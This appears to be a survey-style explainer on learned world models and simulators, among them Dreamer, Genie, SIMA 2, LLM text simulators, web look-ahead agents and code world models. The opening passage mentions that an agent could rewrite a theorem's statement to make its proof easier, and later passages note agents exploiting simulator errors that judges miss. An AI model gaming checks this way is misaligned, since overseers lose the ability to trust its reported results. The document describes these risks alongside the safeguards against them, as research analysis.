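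Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate the 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, then required the agent to prove that each Lean definition gave the correct first few terms. This check catches many wrong definitions but can't show that the conjecture itself was translated correctly, so people also reviewed the results before counting 44 as solved.

General models have an advantage over specialised provers because they can read the original problem as well as the Lean code. While helping to translate a paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, Numina-Lean-Agent found that some statements were incorrect and rewrote them. An agent with this freedom could also rewrite the main theorem to make it easier, so AlphaProof Nexus marks which parts of a file the agent may change, and h1 compares the finished proof with the original statement.

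Neither safeguard helps if the original statement was wrong. Ju and colleagues point out that once Lean has accepted a proof, people need to check only the main statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually a small fraction of the whole. For example, LEAP's proof of one part of a problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth is more than 5,000 lines long.

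## How well do learned models simulate physical and visual worlds?

To simulate places without exact rules, such as kitchens and busy roads, developers train models on video and other recordings. These models are hard to check because nobody can replay a real moment to see where a different action would have led. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from video games, where researchers can check a model's predictions against the game's code. Minecraft has become a standard test. Its players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, mine materials and craft them into tools.

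### DreamerV3 and the first diamonds

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, a program that practises a task inside its own model of that task. It trains three networks together on recordings of its own attempts: a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function).

At each time step t, the world model takes in an image xₜ and goes through four stages:

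1. A sequence model updates a running memory of the past, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action.
2. An encoder uses the image and the memory to produce a compact code, zₜ.
3. A predictor estimates that code from hₜ alone, without the image. This estimate is ẑₜ.
4. Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the image itself.

The third stage lets the program practise without the game. The program starts from a recorded moment, picks an action, uses ẑ in place of the code for a real image, and repeats. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the policy learns from sequences of these codes, so the model doesn't need to generate images.

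The world model's loss has three parts:

l = l_pred + l_dyn + 0.1 · l_rep

The first part penalises wrong predictions of the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The second pulls the estimate ẑ towards the encoder's code, and the third pulls the code towards the estimate, so the encoder favours features the model can predict. The encoder could make prediction trivial by leaving most of the image out of its code. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues gave the third part a small weight and switched off the last two whenever they fell below a threshold.

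Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 depends heavily on learning to reconstruct its input images. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping the model's internal representations, performance dropped much more than when they stopped the reward and value losses from doing so.

To train the actor, DreamerV3 generates rollouts of 16 steps and lets the critic estimate everything after that. The target for each step is

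Rₜ = rₜ + g · cₜ · [(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, g is the discount factor (0.997), and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to later steps of the rollout instead of the critic. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so each rollout covers less than a second of play. The model never has to predict a whole expedition, which keeps its errors from compounding for long. When DreamerV3 plays for real, the actor chooses each action directly, without any look-ahead.

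Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised programs on a wide range of benchmarks covering more than 150 tasks, and it beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power. In Minecraft, it was the first program to find diamonds without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of training tasks. A player has to obtain 12 items in order, in a new world each time, within 36,000 steps. Every copy Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, and training took nine days on one GPU. OpenAI's earlier program, VPT, had used human recordings and 720 GPUs for nine days.

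Finding a diamond at some point in training is a lenient standard, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally. The task was also easier than normal Minecraft because the program could craft an item with a single command and break blocks without holding a key down for long.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of play in the real game. A robot can't safely practise for that long while still incompetent, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave its successor, Dreamer 4, the harder task of learning to find diamonds from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game until the final test. Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

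Dreamer 4's world model has two parts. The tokenizer, with 400 million parameters, compresses each video frame into a small grid of numbers. During training it reconstructs frames with up to 90% of the image hidden, which made the generated videos more consistent. The dynamics model, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters, takes the compressed frames and the actions so far and generates the next frame.

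It generates frames by diffusion, the method behind most image generators. Training mixes a real frame x₁ with random noise x₀:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

The frame is pure noise at τ = 0 and clean at τ = 1. The network learns to predict the clean frame from the mixture. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and moves towards τ = 1 in small steps, typically 64 or more. Each step requires a full run of the network, so generating frames this way is far too slow for a simulator.

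Hafner and colleagues' solution, called shortcut forcing, gives the network a step size. The network learns the smallest steps from real frames, and it learns each larger step by trying to match the result of two steps half its size. After training, four large steps do nearly as well as 64 small ones.

Long videos are also difficult to generate because each frame depends on the ones before it. Diffusion models often predict the direction from the noise to the clean frame, but here this caused subtle errors that built up over time, so Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame itself. It also adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in them.

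The researchers measured how much each change helped by comparing 20-second generated videos with real ones. A lower video distance means a closer match.

| Version of the model | Frames per second | Video distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion, 64 steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| Standard diffusion, 4 steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training, 4 steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predicting and scoring clean frames, with less weight on the noisiest | 9.1 | 102 |
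| Full model, with a more efficient transformer | 21.4 | 57 |

Once the world model can predict video, Dreamer 4 learns a policy and a reward predictor from the recordings. It then improves the policy by trial and error inside the model, with a penalty for straying too far from the human players' behavior. The network that predicts frames is not given the agent's task, so the task can affect the predictions only through the agent's actions. Hafner and colleagues also trained the frame predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings, because a sample rich in successes would have biased the predictions toward success.

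The agent played 1,000 hour-long test games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The version of VPT that had not practiced in the game rarely got past making sticks, although it had learned from about 100 times as much video. Practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest items.

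Dreamer 4's success rate of 0.7% is far from competitive with a program that can practise in the real game. Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed list of intermediate goals during the test, so it didn't have to work out the order of the items. But no earlier program had found a diamond after learning only from recordings. The comparison with imitation also shows that training in a learned model can give a policy abilities that it did not get from imitating the recordings.

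### Playing inside the model

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model directly by having a person play inside it. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace, while the model generated every frame. The researchers compared the model with earlier learned simulators of Minecraft.

| Model | Memory | Frames per second on one H100 GPU | Tasks completed |
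|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 seconds | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 seconds | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 seconds | About 5 (estimate) | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 21 | 14 of 16 |

In Oasis, when the player placed a few blocks, the model would add a large structure the player hadn't built. It had apparently learned that blocks tend to belong to buildings, but not that a block appears only when a player puts it there. Dreamer 4 mostly avoided this mistake, but Hafner and colleagues still call it "far from a full clone of the game". Items in its inventory can be unclear or change over time, and anything off screen for more than 9.6 seconds may come back different.

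The most promising result for other domains is that the model needs few recorded actions. The internet has a great deal of video, but very little of it includes a record of which buttons someone pressed. When the researchers kept all the video but supplied actions for only 100 hours of it, the model gained between 85% and 100% of the accuracy that the full set of actions would have added, depending on the measure. In another test, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still responded well to actions in the game's two other dimensions, which look very different, achieving 76% to 80% of the possible gain. But it needed training video of those dimensions. A model trained without that video made poor predictions there, whereas the game's own code works in all three.

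### Genie 3 and its limits

Dreamer 4's main model simulates a single game, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world from a text description or an image. Genie 2, released in late 2024, could remember a scene for about 10 seconds and was too slow to play in real time, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025).

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced *Genie 3*, a world model that runs at 24 frames a second in high definition. A user can walk through a canyon or a ruined temple and type instructions that change the weather or add a character. The model stores no map of the scene and generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions. When the user turns away from a tree and back, the tree stays in place only if the model can recover it from those earlier frames. The worlds remain largely consistent for several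 minutes, and the model's visual memory goes back about one minute.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter list several limits:

- An agent can do little besides move around. Most other changes come from typed instructions.
- The model can't accurately simulate several independent agents in one world.
- It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
- Text in a scene is often legible only if the prompt includes it.
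- A session lasts a few minutes, not hours.

Genie 3 is hard to compare with Dreamer 4, and Hafner and colleagues left it out of their Minecraft test, because its only controls are camera movements and one general "interact" button. Genie 3 also makes mistakes in physics. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) mentions people who appear to walk backwards, and argues that developers can't trust an unreliable simulated world to train an agent for the real one.

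### SIMA 2 in generated worlds

SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent built on a small Gemini model, shows how developers have used these worlds so far. It looks at the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language and plays with a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it on conventional video games and research simulators, all of which run on hand-written code, then placed it in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, where it could find its way to landmarks it had never seen.

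This is encouraging evidence that skills from games carry over to realistic scenes, but the SIMA Team reported only examples, mainly of navigation. They gave numerical results for conventional games. In Minecraft, which SIMA 2 had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor completed only two types of task.

The SIMA Team also had SIMA 2 teach itself. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. In ASKA, a Viking survival game new to the agent, its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose above 50, the threshold for success, and came close to those of human players. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 can also improve itself in Genie 3's worlds.

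Scoring an agent's performance is harder in a generated world than in a hand-built simulator. In a hand-built simulator, a few lines of code can read a cube's position and confirm that the agent lifted it. Genie 3 doesn't keep an explicit record of object positions, so a person or another model has to judge from the video. The agent could then learn from errors in the generated world that the judge also misses.

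### Genie 4, robots and driving

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. It also generates sound, and other Gemini models help plan events and keep the scene coherent. Yet Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists four of Genie 3's five limits, omitting only the narrow range of actions. The page adds that objects can shift or drift over time, especially in long sessions or after several complex changes.

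In an experiment with robots, Google's Gemini 4 Argon model wrote a step-by-step plan and passed the steps as captions to Genie 4 while Genie 4 generated the video. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes the aim as rehearsing tasks before a robot tries them. But a caption can include the result of an action as well as the action itself. If it describes the gripper lifting a cup, the video may show the cup rising even if a real gripper would have let it slip. To avoid this problem, Dreamer 4 does not use the task as an input when it predicts frames.

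Dreamer 4's own robot test avoids that problem. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on video of a real robot arm, and people then steered the simulated arm to pick up objects and turn over a bowl. The physics looked accurate, but generated video can't show whether the same commands would work on the real arm.

Experiments on physical robots are more convincing because they test learned models in the real world. In DayDreamer, which Zidan and colleagues give as a leading example of world models in robotics, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier version of Dreamer on a four-legged robot. It learned to stand up and walk in about an hour without a hand-built simulator. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) went further towards planning in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model on internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories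 used the model to compare possible actions by their predicted results, and managed the simple tasks of picking up and placing objects. None of the recordings came from those laboratories.

Car companies have also started to use learned simulators. The Free Press Journal, citing Wikipedia, reports that Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 as the basis for a specialised driving model. Driving tests two of Genie 3's stated weaknesses, since the simulator has to model other road users and real junctions. Waymo's specialised model may do better on both. Waymo's adoption of Genie 3 shows that engineers find the technology useful, but a match between simulated and real driving would be stronger evidence of accuracy.

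### What does learned simulation cost?

Running a game's original code takes much less computation than generating the game with a learned model. Dreamer 4 needs an H100, an expensive data-centre GPU, to generate one Minecraft world slightly faster than the game's normal 20 steps a second. DreamerV3 collected 100 million steps from the real game in nine days, or about 130 a second, while also training on a single GPU. At its interactive speed, Dreamer 4 would take about 55 days to generate that many frames on one H100. Generating many rollouts at once would shorten this, but training Dreamer 4 also required between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised chips.

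Hand-built physics engines can be faster still. According to its documentation, Google's Brax engine simulates millions of physics steps a second on Google's chips. A physics step covers a much shorter time than a video frame and doesn't produce an image, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. For a task that a physics engine simulates well enough, a learned video model would have to be much more realistic to justify the extra computation.

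Weather forecasting reverses this comparison, because the hand-written simulation needs a supercomputer to solve equations for air, heat and moisture. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of past weather that produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures than the leading physics-based forecast, which came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In February 2025 the centre put its own learned model into daily use and reported gains of up to 20% over its physics model. It kept the physics model running, and the learned one still relies on a physics-based system to estimate the current weather, from which each forecast starts.

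### Which uses can tolerate the errors?

Weather suits learned models unusually well because decades of records exist and forecasters can soon check their predictions against the real weather. Robots that keep learning in the real world can correct their models in a similar way. If DreamerV3's actor finds a trick that works only in the model, it will try the trick in the real task, fail, and add the failure to the training data. Dreamer 4 gets no such correction during training, so it has to stay close to human behaviour. Its method makes most sense for tasks where practice is dangerous and no good simulator exists. Folding laundry and handling unfamiliar objects are likely examples, since engineers have no exact rules for cloth or for objects they haven't measured.

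Learned video models are still a poor choice for tasks that depend on details staying exactly right for a long time. A planner without an accurate inventory can't determine whether it has enough iron for a pickaxe. The same weakness would matter in a warehouse, where ordinary software already counts the stock exactly. Developers could use code for the counts and a learned model for the movement of objects.

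It is also hard to say how good a learned simulator must be before engineers can rely on it. Zidan and colleagues list inconsistent evaluation among the field's main problems, along with compounding errors and the transfer of skills from simulation to reality. Hafner and colleagues measured how closely generated videos resembled real ones and how many tasks a player could complete. Neither measure would show a car company how often its simulator wrongly depicts a crash as a near miss. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has little data about the events that safety engineers most need to simulate.

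## How well do language models simulate what happens next?

A language-model simulator writes the next state as text, so nobody has to program an engine first, and the model's training text covers far more situations than programmers could code. But its predictions may be wrong, and researchers have mostly measured their accuracy in text games and software tools, where code supplies the right answer.

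### One step in a text game

For *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues built a benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, from 31 small text games with tasks such as boiling water. They recorded 76,369 transitions from the games' code and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. The prompt gives the rules in words, one or two worked examples, every object with its properties, and an action. GPT-4 must return the updated objects, the score and whether the game is over.

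In one example, a kitchen has an empty cup in the sink and the player turns on the tap.

| Property | Before | After the action itself | After the kitchen's own rules run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink is on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cup contains | Nothing | Nothing | Water |
| Stove is on | No | No | No |

The action changes only the sink. A separate rule, which the game applies at every time step whatever the player does, fills the cup. A typical wrong answer would show the sink on and the cup still empty. A planner relying on that answer would look for some other way to get water into the cup.

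GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the direct effects of actions, but at most 49.7% of the changes that happen in the environment on their own. When it had to predict both kinds at once, it missed some environmental changes that it got right when asked about them separately. It handled most on/off properties well and made most of its mistakes on properties that need arithmetic or background knowledge, such as temperatures and camera settings.

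GPT-4's best score was 59.9% on complete transitions in which something changed. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, a ten-step rollout would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time. Four of the researchers also made mistakes, averaging 80% on a sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst. GPT-4 got about half of that sample right.

### Learning when nothing changes

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to train a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to do the same job. They first trained it to imitate answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when its whole prediction matched what happened in the game. In another version, they designed a more detailed reward for this task.

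| Model | Correct when state is unchanged | Correct when state changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With the detailed reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

GPT-4's 51.6% is lower than its best score because it comes from a version of the test in which GPT-4 listed only the differences between the two states.

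The overall scores overstate how well the models predict change. They imply that about 59% of the test cases involve no change, so a program that copied the old state would score about 59%, slightly more than the small model achieved with the simple reward. Reinforcement learning added 35 percentage points on unchanged states and only 9 on changed ones. The model mostly learned to recognize when nothing changes, which is useful but easier than predicting what a change will be.

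### Do newer models do better?

No 2026 model appears to have a published score on this test. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey from June 2026, still cites the 2024 results as evidence that prompted language models are unreliable simulators.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. It covers 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. The model receives the stored data, the call and the tool's code, and has to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. Because the prompt includes the code, the test partly measures how well the model predicts what a program will do.

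The seven models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them got the data right at least 99% of the time when nothing changed. When something did change, they got it right only 10% to 23% of the time, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. A larger set of 1,300 calls shows how quickly accuracy falls with the number of changes:

| Changes to the data | Range of scores across the seven models |
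|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 5 | 1–6% |

Some of these errors were unavoidable. If a tool records when someone completed a task, no model can work out the exact time from the prompt. But many were plain mistakes. In one case, a tool accepted a call that added three wildlife sightings to a database, but four models predicted that it would reject them. Three of the four gave invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, as the reason, although the latitudes were valid and the tool's code had no such check. The models seem to have predicted what software of this kind often does rather than what this program does.

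Training a language model on recorded transitions greatly improves its predictions when the environment is simple. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on tens of thousands of recorded attempts in each of several text environments, including ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). They compared the trained model's predictions with those of larger models that saw only three examples. They also had seven agents work through tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment.

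| Environment | Best prompted model, per step | Trained model, per step | Agents' success in the real environment | Success when replaying actions chosen in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

In ALFWorld, agents did almost as well working in the simulator as in ALFWorld itself. The single-step accuracy figures for TextWorld are probably too low, because a prediction counts as wrong if it describes the right state in different words. WebShop was harder because the simulator had to predict which products a search would return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's replayed success rose from 56% of its normal level to nearly 100%.

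The near-perfect scores depend on ALFWorld and SciWorld already running on exact code, which produced the training data, and on the simulator receiving a full description of the starting state. The trained model also did worse with agents whose behaviour differed from its training data. In WebShop, the weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, kept only 16% of its normal success.

### Choosing what to click

A web agent can use a simulator to look ahead before it clicks. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced, repeats these steps:

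1. A language model looks at the current page and proposes several actions.
2. It removes the ones that seem irrelevant.
3. For each remaining action, a language model describes in a sentence or two how the page would change.
4. A language model scores each imagined result: 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages several such scores.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest score and starts again from the real page that follows.

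Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acted without looking ahead. On VisualWebArena, which runs copies of websites on the researchers' own machines, they could also compare it with a tree search that actually clicked through the pages and reset the site to go back.

| Benchmark | No look-ahead | WebDreamer with GPT-4o | Tree search on the actual pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copied sites) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
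| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not feasible |

Simulation produced about 70% of the improvement that tree search did, and it was four to five times faster. On the classified-advertising site, for instance, the average task took 184 seconds with WebDreamer and 749 with tree search. The gains on live sites are less certain because the tests were small: Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks, and the improvement there was five more tasks completed.

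WebDreamer's performance depended on the quality of its simulator. With a small, untrained model as the simulator, it did slightly worse on VisualWebArena than the agent with no look-ahead. Training that model on 3.1 million examples of web interactions raised WebDreamer's success rate from 17.2% to 21.9%. Wu and colleagues also tested their reinforcement learning method on web pages. It raised the simulator's accuracy from 49.9% to 65.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented changes, but the agent that used this simulator improved only from 12.1% to 14.3%.

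Looking ahead is most valuable before an action the agent can't undo. In WebShop, an attempt ends at checkout, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two checks per task, all seven agents improved. GPT-5 rose from 51.0% to 53.3%, and GPT-4-turbo from 17.7% to 33.3%. Allowing more checks sometimes reduced the benefit.

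### Why a poor simulator can rank actions well

Suppose an agent is shopping for a USB stick and has to choose between the links "Electronics" and "Garden". A language model will correctly predict that the first page sells computer accessories and the second sells plants, which is all the agent needs to choose. The model's description of the electronics page will still be wrong in almost every detail, because it can't predict which ten products the page will show.

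A simulator's errors matter when ranking actions only if they change the order. If the true values of two actions are 0.8 and 0.4, and the simulator underrates both by 0.3, the better action still ranks first. The order changes only if the simulator underrates the better action by at least 0.4 more than it underrates the other. WebDreamer also looks just one step ahead, which Gu and colleagues found worked best, so its errors have little chance to build up.

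Recognising a plausible outcome is also easier than writing one out. *R-WoM* (2025) gave models a page and an action, then asked them to choose between the real next page and a similar-looking one from elsewhere in the same task. They chose correctly more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Ranking becomes unreliable when the actions differ only in details the simulator gets wrong. For example, two sellers may offer the same USB stick, one with free delivery and one without, and a simulator that outputs made-up prices can't help the agent choose between them. Researchers therefore need to measure usefulness as well as accuracy. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) measures usefulness by dividing the reward an agent earns with each simulator by the reward it would earn with a perfect one.

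A perfect simulator may not help much either, if the agent can't judge the predicted outcomes. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 360 desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. The agent read a tutorial for each task and proposed three actions at every step, and the same language model then chose one. In some runs, the researchers also gave the model a forecast of each action's result before it chose. To produce a perfect forecast, they saved the state of the virtual computer, carried out each action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state.

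| What the judge saw besides the tutorial | Success with Qwen3-VL-32B | Success with Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Written forecast, one step ahead | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| Real screenshot, one step ahead | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| Real screenshots, three steps ahead | 58.0% | 72.3% |

Even real screenshots of what happened next made almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues found that the judge often failed to recognise progress or to notice that the task was complete. Forecasts helped when the agent had no tutorial, which fits WebDreamer's results. A tutorial already describes what each step should do, so it can replace much of what a simulator would add, and it needs far fewer resources.

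### Simulated practice for agents

Language-model simulators can also generate experience for training agents, which is useful because real websites and software are slow to practise on, hard to reset, and take a lot of engineering to copy realistically. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues introduced DreamGym, in which a language model reasons about each of the agent's actions and writes the next state and the feedback. They reported improvements of more than 30% over all their baselines on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was practical but expensive, agents trained only on DreamGym's synthetic experience matched those trained in the real environment.

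Li and colleagues made a similar comparison, but trained agents on recorded successes instead of using reinforcement learning. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful attempts from the simulator did as well as one trained on 1,000 from the real environment. However, they had trained their standard SciWorld simulator on 40,000 real attempts. Synthetic experience saves effort only if developers can reuse the simulator often enough to make up for the work of training it, or can apply it to tasks for which they have little data.

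Developers are trying to reduce the work needed for each environment by training one simulator for many. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven, including web browsing, Android phones, computer terminals and internet search. Li and colleagues found that training on several environments together usually improved accuracy when each had only 1,000 recorded attempts, but it made predictions worse for a collection of software tools that had little in common with the other environments.

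Training requires a more accurate simulator than ranking does, because an agent can learn the wrong behavior from the simulator's mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that the agent can't see many of these mistakes. In calls that should have changed at least three items of data, four of the models often got the data wrong, and in 50% to 64% of those failures the tool's reply was still exactly right. For example, a simulated shop could confirm an order without reducing its stock, and an agent trained there could learn to sell the same item twice. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for simulation was only slightly more accurate overall than the best of the seven larger models (45.3% against 42.3%), and it also failed on most calls with five or more changes.

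### Websites, people and organisations

Outside developers have no exact simulator of a live website. An online shop is a program, so its own code could simulate most of it exactly, but the owner keeps the code and database private. Researchers can copy a few sites for experiments, and VisualWebArena shows that searching such a copy works better than searching pages predicted by a language model. An agent that has to work on any site will rarely have a copy.

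Nobody has an exact simulator of a person. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict, among other things, how a customer will reply to a service agent. In its examples, the model considers several likely replies before settling on one. It predicts the meaning of the next state instead of the exact wording, which suits conversation better because a customer could say the same thing in many ways. A test against recorded conversations can still count a sensible prediction as wrong, because it contains only the reply the customer happened to give.

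Organisations are also hard to simulate because of their size. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic state may be too large to fit faithfully into one prompt, so the simulator can miss the fact that decides what happens next. In a company, that fact might be in an old email or in a manager's head. People also change their behaviour in response to forecasts, which is called reflexivity. Zidan and colleagues list it among the main obstacles to world models in business and finance. If a company's staff learn that a simulator predicts a project will fail, they may abandon it or work harder on it, and either response changes the outcome.

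## Can language models write exact simulators themselves?

A language model can write a program to predict each state instead of predicting it itself. A planner can then run this program, called a code world model, millions of times without calling the language model again. As *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* points out, the program gives the same result every time it runs, so people can reproduce its predictions and test them. If it matches the task's rules in every case, it is as exact as AlphaZero's rules engine, but finding out whether it does is difficult.

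### From written rules to a working program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used this method to play two-player games. Their system prepares for a new game as follows:

1. It plays five games with random moves and records every state, legal move and reward.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules in ordinary language, along with the five records, and writes a set of Python functions. These list the legal moves, compute the next state, give the odds of chance events such as dice rolls, work out what each player can see, and score the result.
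3. The system turns every recorded step into tests. The program passes if it runs without crashing and its output matches the record.
4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and rewrites the program. The system keeps several versions and usually repairs those that pass the most tests or that it has seldom tried to repair. It stops when a version passes every test or the budget of calls runs out.
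5. Monte Carlo tree search plans in the finished program, with 1,000 simulations per move.

Gemini can also write a value function for the search. The records contain no correct values to test the function against, so the system generates several functions and chooses one through a tournament.

Suppose Gemini's first program for noughts and crosses checks for three in a row along rows and columns but not diagonals. If one of the five recorded games ended in a diagonal win, the program will treat that game as unfinished, the test will fail, and Gemini will probably fix the mistake. Otherwise, the program will pass every test despite the mistake.

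### Results on ten games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not have seen the code in training. In five of the games, including backgammon and new variants of chess and of noughts and crosses, both players see everything. The planner beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in all five, and played about as well as a planner using the games' real code.

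The other five games hide information, so the planner has to guess what it can't see, such as an opponent's cards. Gemini writes an extra function that takes what a player has seen and produces a full history that could have led to it, including the deal. To test this function, the system runs the history through the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things. The planner matched or beat Gemini in four of these games, bringing the total to nine out of ten, and did worse in Hand of war, one of the new games. The win at gin rummy means little because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time.

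The hidden-information games also show that a program can pass its tests and still be far from exact. Lehrach and colleagues checked the finished programs on 10,000 steps from 100 new games, some played by a planner instead of at random.

| Game | Correct on the recorded games | Correct on new games | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4 |
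| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 500 |

Gin rummy has a complicated scoring phase with several stages, and 500 calls were not enough to get it right. Three of the four programs that passed every test still made mistakes in new games.

In a harder version of the experiment, the records left out the hidden information, as they would if the system had learned only by playing. The programs became less accurate, but the planner still matched or beat Gemini. *Mind-Studio* (2026), another system for games with hidden information, does less repair. In each of at most three rounds, it replays recorded steps, shows a language model up to 20 mismatches and asks for a patch.

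### Can a program pass every test and still lose?

In the single-author preprint *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) examined what these tests can miss and found that they missed nothing in simple games. GPT-5.4-mini or a similar model wrote a program for noughts and crosses that passed the tests. Aguilar Martín then compared the program with the true rules in all 5,478 positions that can occur and found no mistake that could affect a planner. A language model can therefore write an exact simulator, at least for a game this small and well known.

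Larger games are more of a problem because the tests come from random play, and a planner doesn't play at random. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak to a chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues invented, which uses a 5×5 board and ends when a player captures the enemy general. If both generals survive for 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random players usually lose a general long before that, so the tiebreak decides only about 2.5% of random games, but it decides about half the games between competent planners.

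To isolate the effect of the missing tiebreak, he used a hand-written program that was correct in every other respect. It could score 100% on sampled steps that didn't include the tiebreak, and it was right in over 98% of the positions the planner visited. Counting a draw as half a win, a planner using this program scored an average of 0.404 per game against a planner with the full rules, compared with a baseline of 0.495 when both planners had the full rules. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091, with a range of 0 to 0.19 across 20 repetitions of the experiment.

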